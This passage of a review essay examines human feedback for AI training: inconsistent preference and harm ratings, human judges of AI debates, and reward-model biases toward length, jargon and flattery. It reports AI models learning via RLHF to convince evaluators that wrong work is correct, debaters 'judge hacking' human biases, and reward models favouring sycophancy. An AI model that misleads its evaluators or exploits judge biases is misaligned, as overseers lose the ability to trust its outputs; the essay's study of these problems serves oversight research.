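| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

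These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The sorting is also partly circular, because they classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. This helps explain why every inconsistent score for a greeting ended up in that group. The other answers on the screen may also have affected the scores. For example, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might deserve 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to a warmer one.

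### The same request in different words

PRISM's scores measure how good an answer is. For harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs that were similar in meaning. They found seven and judged that three of these asked for the same thing in different words.

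| Subject of the pair | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such gaps as constructed preferences, because the raters seem to have responded to wording instead of meaning.

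Nobody asked the raters why their scores differed, but the two pairs with large gaps may have different causes for them. For the software pair, the averages were nearly equal, so some raters must have scored the second wording higher and others lower, as they would if many were unsure. For the reactor pair, raters scored one wording about 15 points higher on average. That looks more like a shared response to a cue in the text, though some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests.

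In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one request to seem more harmful, and 7.9% of ratings went the other way by more than 15 points. They took these reversals as signs of non-attitudes. But one researcher decided which request should be worse, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, a question about self-injury was supposed to seem less harmful when the user said they wanted to avoid the risks. A rater who suspected a pretext, and so rated that version much more harmful, would count as having no real attitude.

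Inconsistency may also come from hard cases. Raters rarely changed their scores on the harmless question about executives, but Li and colleagues deliberately weighted the dataset toward borderline requests. They had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, then took 64% of the final set from the middle three levels. As with the choices between kidney patients, people can have stable priorities and still waver when a case is close. Such wavering could easily explain a score moving from 60 to 40, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a move from 100 to 0.

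### What happens when developers filter out inconsistent raters

If some ratings contain no preference, developers might want to remove the raters who produce them. To identify those raters, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

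They take a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But requests on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose a rater gives five increasingly harmful privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and uses the scale the same way on other themes. The ratio will be about 1, although the rater has tracked the harm perfectly. Someone who gives all five requests 80 will get a ratio of 0. The measure may therefore give better scores to people who judge by topic than to those who notice differences in severity.

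The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They report in the main text that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests, but in the appendix they report 17 of 150, or 11%. Keeping only the inconsistent raters flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two counts.

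Some of those flips might have happened anyway, because many verdicts in a dataset full of borderline requests depend on a few raters. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the researchers kept a random half of the raters.

The filter also tends to remove lenient judgments, because the raters it excludes are more lenient on average. It does not appear to single out a demographic group, since race, sex, age, education and politics barely predicted the ratio. But lenient raters sometimes know more about the content. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group when content was about Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women. For content about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm, so neither strict nor lenient raters are always the better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would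 improve a reward model.

Their other suggestions target non-attitudes more directly. Developers could show each rater 5 to 8% of the items twice, well apart, and let raters say they are unsure. NIST's expert raters could answer "unable to determine" when asked whether an application had broken its rules, and they did so for 111 of 741 labels. Without that option, they would have had to answer yes or no, and a developer could not have distinguished those 111 answers from real judgments.

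### Written reasons and harm scores

Written reasons might help separate a considered harm rating from a guess, but in the experiments with swapped answers, people also wrote plausible reasons for choices they never made. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, collected 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. The instructions didn't mention image quality, yet some raters called distorted faces disturbing. Others commented on the intent of the prompt, despite instructions to focus on the image.

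Comments expressing concern about care, equality or purity tended to come with higher harm scores. But raters commented on only about 17% of the images they rated, and a third of the raters never commented. Raters may also mention cues that didn't affect their scores. One rater noted a slightly distorted face but said the image was not harmful at all. To find out how much distortion mattered, Wang and colleagues would have had to compare harm scores for otherwise similar images with and without it.

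Li and colleagues estimated which features predicted harm ratings. People rated requests as more harmful when they involved harm to children, self-harm or crime, and less harmful when they involved psychological or social harm. These and other features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' own traits explained about 2%. Li and colleagues did not ask the raters which features had mattered.

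In *Who and What?* (2026), the most reliable predictors of a rater's toxicity rating were whether they thought the post was fine to see and whether they wanted it removed. No linguistic feature was as reliable. However, these opinions are also judgments of the post, so they don't show what in the text the rater was responding to.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the reasons safety raters give with the weights fitted to their harm scores. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025) comes close, but in another field. After 27 people had judged texts for signs of dementia, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any patterns that helped, without showing them a list. Eighteen replied, and 65% of the cues they named matched features the researchers had measured. Raters also mentioned all four features that significantly predicted the group's judgments.

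This is encouraging, because nobody had suggested the cues to them. But it doesn't show that the people who named a cue were the ones who relied on it. Researchers could ask the same open question after a harm-rating task like the one in *PluriHarms*. With 150 ratings from each person, they could estimate how much weight each rater gave to a few cues and compare that with the rater's answer.

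## Human judges of AI debates

Preference raters and harm raters usually work alone, so nobody points out to them that an answer is padded, or that its calm tone makes a dangerous instruction look harmless. In a debate, an opposing AI system can point out these problems to the judge. But a debater trained on judges' verdicts learns to do whatever wins, so debate leads to true answers only if judges respond more to sound arguments than to persuasive style.

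Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should test whether people can judge debates well. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument, and who drops a bias once someone reveals it, could reach answers they would never have found alone. But if judges accept claims that fit their prejudices, debaters would learn to make more of them. Debate may work only when judges meet some threshold of ability, and Irving and Askell did not know whether people meet it.

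They also pointed out that researchers don't need to wait for better AI, because people could play the debaters. The researchers would have to know the right answer, the wrong answer would have to seem plausible, and the judge would have to be able to check some of the facts, which would rule out a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

### Debates about short stories

Most of the early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, using up to three short quotations. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All could search the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw both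 the quotations and the arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

Longer arguments did slightly better. For every 10 extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose the answer it supported rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with judges who saw only the story. Each extra quotation added about 4.2 points. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length did not indicate which answer was right. Longer arguments may still have made a more convincing case, since the writers decided how much to write.

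A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different design. They hid the story from the judge, highlighted quotations that matched it word for word, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. They did so in 74% of cases in a comparison called consultancy, where a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

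The researchers read the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the likely causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round. The researchers blamed superficial behaviour in 13% and rhetoric or style in 8%. Style could still have mattered often, because the researchers tagged only wrong verdicts, and a judge who goes by style will often be right by luck.

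In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and limited each transcript to 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who read the whole story would probably get at least 89% right, so judges who saw a debate did nearly as well.

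These judges were not typical raters, because Khan and colleagues kept only 21 of the 30 people they started with, partly according to how well they explained their verdicts. The experiments with switched answers showed that people can write a good explanation for a choice they never made, so the selection may have favoured articulate judges without favouring self-aware ones.

The claim in the paper's title comes from a separate tournament with AI judges. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having a model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They then rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess:

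P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the bigger its advantage when defending the right answer, and the more accurate the judge became. But when the judge heard from only one adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate.

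The tournament is only indirect evidence about people, but the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern. Their accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the skilled human debaters. Skilled people seemed to make debates more informative and single-adviser sessions more misleading than GPT-4 did, although the differences between human and AI debaters could be due to chance.

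### Debates about real claims

Judges may already have strong views about a vaccine, whereas they have no reason to favour either answer to a question about an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of vaccines and masks. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered before and after questioning either two debaters or one adviser, all played by GPT-4o.

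Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it nearly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). With the adviser, accuracy fell most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 56.0%. When an adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only about half the time.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. The gain within the debate sessions does not depend on this comparison, but less careful judges might gain less.

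In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each of the 507 participants, spread across five conditions, judged only one session, so practice could not affect the result. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic flight. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

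Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the basic debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise was statistically significant, but the judges had started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. In another condition, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after a debate and stayed at about that level when the judges then discussed it with each other. Debate thus seems to help people judge real claims, but they remain far less accurate than the judges of short stories.

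### Knowing when a verdict is right

Judges in these experiments also said how confident they were. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence. To encourage honest reports, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge prolonged the debate

A judge who gives the right answer a 90% probability loses only 0.15 points, while one who gives it 1% loses 6.6. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops loses one point. Judges lost an average of 0.89 points in human debates and 1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by reporting 50% and stopping. Even in debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

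The judges in Khan and colleagues' study were underconfident. When the researchers kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates about real claims, where judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who chose 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time.

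Rahman and colleagues scored judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates (0.231) and worse after consultancy, where they had a single adviser (0.335).

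A well-calibrated judge knows how far to trust their own verdicts, but may not know which cues drive them. They might have learned from experience that they are usually right when they feel sure, without knowing whether a quotation, a long argument or a firm tone makes them feel sure. Developers can therefore use good calibration to discard doubtful verdicts, but not to find out what debaters would gain by writing longer arguments.

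### Judges' reasons and the cues behind their verdicts

Several of these studies collected both judges' reasons and information about what went with their verdicts or errors:

| Study | Reasons that judges gave | What researchers examined as influences on verdicts or errors |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | A survey about strategy after many judgments | Argument length and number of quotations |
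| Michael and colleagues | Comments during the debate, then explanations after seeing the right answer | Debaters' skill and honesty, and causes of error tagged by hand |
| Khan and colleagues | Explanations of their verdicts | Debate or consultancy, confidence, and causes of error |
| Rahman and colleagues | Comments in each round and a final justification | Prior belief, initial confidence and the adviser's position |

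Carro and colleagues analysed prior beliefs and confidence, but their main results include no written reasons.

None of the studies' main results compare the reasons a judge gave with the weights fitted to that judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues came closest to using the reasons. They read judges' explanations of wrong verdicts and concluded that the most common problem was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it chose poor quotations. Their analysis does not show whether the judges knew what had swayed them.

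Of the 91 judges who answered Parrish and colleagues' survey, 51 said they had chosen to use the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as misleading. The researchers found no significant link between such reports and accuracy. They could also have tested the reports by checking whether argument length predicted the 21 judges' choices. Length should have had no effect if these judges really ignored the arguments. If they favoured longer arguments as much as the other judges did, their reports were probably wrong, although 21 people might be too few to tell.

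A more detailed test could use Michael and colleagues' transcripts, because judges reported a new probability every round, usually with a comment. In one published example, the debaters argued over why a Russian spy had sold weapons to two Cubans. Debater A, who was right, said the spy wanted scapegoats. The judge first gave A a 30% chance of being right, complaining that "A didn't mention arms at all". A pointed out that the quotation did mention them. The judge apologised and moved to 60%, then to 99% after another round, noting that A's evidence came later in the story and "B hasn't contested any of it".

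An analyst could convert these probabilities to log-odds, where the judge's last two moves are increases of 1.25 and 4.19, and fit

change in log-odds for A = b + w₁ × difference in new quotations + w₂ × difference in length + w₃ × difference in confident wording + w₄ × difference in points left unanswered

Each difference is A's value minus B's in that round. The 154 human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, which gives about 400 changes to analyse. The researchers assigned the answers at random, and Debater B always wrote after A once the opening statements were over. A negative b in those later rounds would therefore suggest that judges favour whoever speaks last, although it might also reflect where each speech appears on the screen. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* compared debates in which the two sides take turns with debates in which they write simultaneously, and found a significant bias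 towards the second debater when they took turns.

Other people, who could not see the probabilities, would then sort the judges' comments by the reason given. If judges who mention unanswered points also respond more strongly to them, that is evidence of self-insight. If longer speeches persuade judges but hardly any judges mention length, they may not know it affects them. The comments are better evidence than the explanations on the feedback form, because judges filled in the form after learning whether they had been right. A judge who has just learned they were wrong can easily find a fault in their reasoning that did not affect the verdict.

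This evidence is limited because only 19 people took part, and all of them served as both debaters and judges, so there is little data on each judge. Judges also wrote their comments to direct the debaters, not to explain their own thinking. A skilled debater may both quote well and write confidently, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Researchers could get stronger evidence by rewriting one side of a finished debate to sound more confident without changing its claims, and showing the two versions to different judges. They could then ask the judges what had mattered, first with an open question and then with a list.

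### Can debate make up for what judges don't know?

Defenders of debate can reply that judges do not need to know which cues sway them. If a dishonest debater wins a judge over with a confident falsehood, the opponent can quote the passage that contradicts it. The results with short stories support this reply, since judges who had not read a story became nearly as accurate as people who had. Those judges could have reached the right verdict without knowing how they did so.

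But the reply depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw and having evidence that the judge can check. Khan and colleagues admit that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments with physics questions in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. They did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates.

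Debaters can rebut a false claim more easily than they can rebut an opponent's style. Irving and Askell hoped that debate could expose some hidden influences on judges. They describe an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. If a debater had to argue that an employer should reject someone because of their name, the argument would look obviously racist, and some judges might change their minds. But a debater could also exploit the prejudice without mentioning the name, and Irving and Askell warn that an AI system might learn to use coded racial language. The prejudice would then affect the verdict without appearing as a claim that the opponent could answer.

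A debater can still point out that an opponent only sounds confident, but must first realise that this confidence is swaying the judge. In an informal debate about computer science that Irving and Askell ran, the judge misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest side. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the debate about the spy, the judge stated a mistaken reason and A could correct it at once. Judges can't ask for this help with a cue they haven't noticed. However, speaking up may not matter much on average, since Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

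Debate could also cancel out a cue that neither side mentions, provided both sides can use it equally. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow

logit P(honest side wins) = 1.0 × difference in quality of argument + 0.8 × difference in confident wording

If the honest debater argues one unit better and sounds just as confident, it wins 73% of the time. If it argues equally well but admits its doubts and sounds 1.5 units less confident, the logit falls to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and it wins only 45% of the time. The judge uses the same weights in both cases, but they cause harm only when the honest debater sounds less sure. In ordinary ratings, an assertive style led raters to miss errors even when they were told to check the facts.

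The recent experiments removed many such differences. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, with equal word limits. Carro and colleagues did the same, and also had the debaters write simultaneously and showed each debate in both orders. These controls are sensible for testing whether arguments help, but because of them, good accuracy doesn't show that judges ignore length, order or tone. AI debaters trained to win might find differences that the researchers didn't think to remove. Carro and colleagues call exploiting a judge's biases "judge hacking", and cite an experiment in which debaters learned to do this to an AI judge. To test the defence with human judges, researchers could let the dishonest side write more, or sound more certain, and measure how often the honest side still wins.

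## What training does with unreported cues, and how they can be corrected

AI debaters could learn to use cues that a judge has not noticed. A language model in ordinary RLHF can do the same, because some ways of raising its reward are much easier than others. Suppose a reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0.9, like the invented rater who claimed to care only about accuracy. The language model can almost always write more, and each extra unit of length raises its score as much as 1.8 extra units of accuracy.

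### How training enlarges a small preference

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. Training on a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's usual improvement. But longer answers may also have had more content, so these results do not isolate the effect of length.

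Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one cue at a time. They studied length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using 100 requests for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of the cue, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the preferred version.

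The researchers then gave the pairs to four reward models and to three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old). People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the language-model judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, which a developer comparing only the overall rates would have missed. Across all five cues, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

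Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, it was the preferred answer only 54.4% of the time. Yet the trained reward models favoured jargon far more than people did, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. The training data may not be the only cause, because the language models on which the reward models were built could already have been biased towards technical wording.

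People also liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than the training data would suggest. The researchers think a cue may stand out more when it is the main difference between two answers. If so, raters may reward jargon when it comes with other qualities but reject it when they notice it. That would be a good reason not to treat every fitted weight as something raters want.

Training can also make mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check models' computer programs and answers to reading questions. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that the work was correct, but no better at the tasks.

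The researchers also tried rewarding a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had not been rewarded for explaining its answers well, so people often said they were unsure. Raters may therefore not like a model any better after a bias is corrected, and a developer who used their approval to judge the correction could discard a real improvement.

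### Swapped labels and shared biases

Wu examined whether developers can notice bad labels by testing a reward model. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, trained two reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data, and tested them on pairs with the original labels.

Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which Wu treats as the strength of the reward signal. For the larger model, the gap halved when about 33% were swapped. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed much less. The table gives the smaller model's results. Its last column shows how often the model preferred a different answer than it did after training on the original labels.

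| Swapped training labels | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50%, at random | 17.4 | 44% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | – | 23% |
| 30%, the closest pairs | – | 40% |

The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain why accuracy holds up. If raters prefer answer A with probability P and a fault swaps a share s of the labels, the data will show A winning with probability

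P′ = (1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P)

Suppose P is 90% and s is 16%. A then appears to win about 77% of the time, and its lead in the reward model falls from 2.2 points to 1.2. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer is ahead, and A still is. The order changes only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

Swapping the closest pairs did far more damage than swapping the clearest ones. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. Minor cues are also most likely to decide a rater's choice in these pairs.

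Wu also tested whether the damage carried over to the answers that a reward model selects. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. By those scores, choosing from many answers brought a clear gain when the labels were good and none when half of them were swapped. Every reward model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, because the best of 64 scores can't be lower than the best of the first 32. A developer therefore shouldn't take rising scores as a sign of better answers.

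Random swaps are a poor model of a bias that raters share. They weaken every preference without favouring long answers over short ones, so enough labels will still recover the correct order. A shared bias can reverse that order, and collecting more labels from similar raters won't correct it. The invented rater, for example, picked the less accurate answer in about 60% of the pairs where that answer was also one unit longer.

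Held-out labels usually come from the same raters, so testing on them favours reward models that share the raters' bias. A reward model that judged such pairs purely on accuracy would disagree with 60% of the labels, while one that had learned to reward length would score better. Wu could test against the original labels, but a developer whose raters all favour length has no unbiased set. Wu's percentages therefore don't show how much shared bias a reward model can tolerate.

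### Written reasons and separate scores

The simplest correction is to ask raters why they chose an answer and discard the labels for which they give bad reasons. This works only if raters can name the cue, but Wu's raters gave plausible reasons even for answers they had not chosen.

Raters' written reasons are still informative, because they often describe real differences between the answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* compares 5,000 of these reasons with the output of a method that automatically detects how two answers differ. The method flags about four differences per pair, such as more practical steps or a more optimistic tone. A language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one flagged difference, while 33.3% matched at least one of four differences that the method had not flagged for that pair. But the method flags differences whether or not they affected the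 rater's choice, so a match does not show that the difference caused the choice.

Rubrics require less self-knowledge from raters. Raters score accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, and the developer decides how much each should count, so raters don't need to know how they would weigh the attributes themselves. But they still have to judge each attribute on its own, which the halo effect makes difficult.

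The names of the attributes can also hide a problem. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored explanations of mathematical and logical answers on 12 attributes and used the scores to predict human preferences. Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the best predictors, but the researchers defined plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", which a developer would not want to reward. In public votes from Chatbot Arena, conciseness counted against an answer when Gemini supplied the scores and in its favour when a model called OLMo did. Because the scores came from language models and the researchers, the study shows which attributes predicted raters' choices but not whether the raters could have scored those attributes reliably.

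The feedback format can also change the judgment. *Peering Through Preferences* reports that preferences inferred from separate ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In the human data, the two formats produced opposite winners in only about 14% of comparisons.

The format still affected which training method seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then used each to select answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained model. So a developer who introduces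 a rubric shouldn't assume it measures the same preference more precisely.

### Questions about concrete features

Questions about concrete features are easier to answer than questions about broad values. In PRISM, requests for shorter or longer answers were a better guide to how much weight raters gave length than their ratings of abstract priorities were. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on questions about concrete features. A person chooses between two items, such as mushrooms with different colours, shapes and weights, and also says which features mattered. The method treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant.

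The method then makes new training examples by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options. If someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only colour, the method adds a pair in which a heavy green mushroom beats a light red one. With six features and only one mentioned, a single choice yields 31 extra pairs. In a study with 36 people, training on these extra pairs as well produced more accurate reward models than training on the choices alone, especially when few features mattered.

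However, the researchers had told these participants how many points each feature was worth and asked them to choose accordingly, so the experiment didn't test whether people can report weights of their own.

The method assumes more self-insight from raters than any other correction here does. An imperfect report can still help, because if a rater never mentions length, the extra pairs will teach the reward model to ignore it. But suppose the invented rater picks a long, less accurate answer and sincerely says that accuracy was the reason. Exchanging the lengths gives a pair in which a short, less accurate answer beats a long, more accurate one, which pushes the reward model towards favouring inaccuracy. Peng and colleagues also recognise that exchanging features may be hard in text, where a writer can't swap the lengths of two answers without changing something else.

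### Training raters

Developers could also teach raters how to judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short stretches of play. They could choose the stretch that earned more points or the one closer to the best possible play. These two rules can conflict, because a vehicle may pick up a coin while driving away from the goal.

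Training in either rule moved choices significantly towards it, with 10 people in each group. When people then played a different game, only training in the points rule still had a clear effect. The other rule was harder to calculate, and people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. People also tended to follow that rule without training, so there was less room for improvement.

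Rewording the question took less effort but was less effective. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the points rule. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect on choices in the same game. In a version that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards another. Developers would therefore have to test their wording.

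Raters don't need to know what drove their earlier judgments to benefit from this kind of training, because they only have to follow a rule, which in this experiment specified what to calculate. But raters told to ignore length can't correct for its influence without some idea of how large it is. Training is therefore likely to work better when it gives raters a specific task, such as listing the claims in an answer and checking each one. Even so, raters in the experiment on assertive answers missed most factual errors despite instructions to check facts.

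Training raters also means that their labels partly reflect what the developer taught them rather than their own judgment. That is reasonable if the raters are standing in for the designers, but harder to defend if the developer wants to know what a community thinks.

### What raters read

Recording how raters read avoids relying on self-report. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 raters uncovered blurred text by moving a cursor over it. They often decided before reaching the end, skipping an average of about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They returned to the chosen answer in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%.

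Such records can show that a rater's stated reason is doubtful. If a rater praises the warning at the end of an answer but never uncovered it, the warning can't have led to the choice. The records can't show how much a passage mattered, and they are least useful for judging the influence of length, because a rater can see that a blurred answer is long without reading any of it.

Developers could use the traces to find labels that need a second look. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, and raters who switched back and forth between the answers were more likely to disagree. But raters who agreed had not read a larger share of the words than those who disagreed, so discarding labels from everyone who skimmed could remove many good ones. A rater may reasonably stop reading an answer that is plainly worse.

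### Finding cues in the data and removing them

Statistical methods don't require raters to know their own cues, but the analyst has to know which cues to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reduces this problem by finding cues automatically. The method represents the difference in meaning between two answers as a long list of numbers, then trains a small network to rebuild that list using only a few of 32 features. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes the feature in words. A regression then estimates how each feature relates to raters' choices, with answer length held constant.

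On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, these features scored 0.67 on average and an ordinary reward model scored 0.77. The features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, in a form that people can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly turns preference data into written principles that a developer can inspect for bias.

The features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. This matters less to a developer than to a psychologist, because a language model can learn a pattern in the labels whatever its cause. A more serious limitation is that the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their representation of the text was unlikely to capture correctness. The method could therefore show that raters like definite answers, but not how often the definite answers they chose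 were wrong.

Once a developer has found a cue, they can include it in the regression and leave it out of the final score, as Arena does with length and formatting. This removes too much if the cue is correlated with something valuable. Suppose raters give useful detail a weight of 0.6 and length itself 0.3, and detail rises by half a unit for each extra unit of length. An analyst who measures only length will estimate its weight as 0.6 (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5), and removing it will also remove a preference for detail that makes up half of that weight.

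Retraining on edited examples is more precise, provided the edits change only the intended cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had much of a given cue, added the cue to the rejected answer and left it labeled as rejected. A reward model trained on enough of these examples learns that the cue doesn't make an answer better. The table shows how this changed the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people.

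| Cue | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The correction worked well for vagueness and jargon, which the reward models had favoured far more than people did. It backfired slightly for lists and sycophancy, where the reward models' preference had been no stronger than people's. The retraining assumed that each cue was a fault, but people like lists. In the original test, they chose the version with a list about as often as the reward models, which chose it in 89.5% of pairs.

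### Model judges

A developer could replace human raters with a language model. It is much easier to measure how much each cue affects a model's judgments than a person's, because the developer can show the model the same pair in both orders, or edit one sentence and ask again, thousands of times if necessary. This helps only if the developer takes those measurements. Flattery swayed the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested more than it swayed people, and GPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent as people between ratings and comparisons.

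Wu tested whether 15 models would accept a false account of their own choices. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

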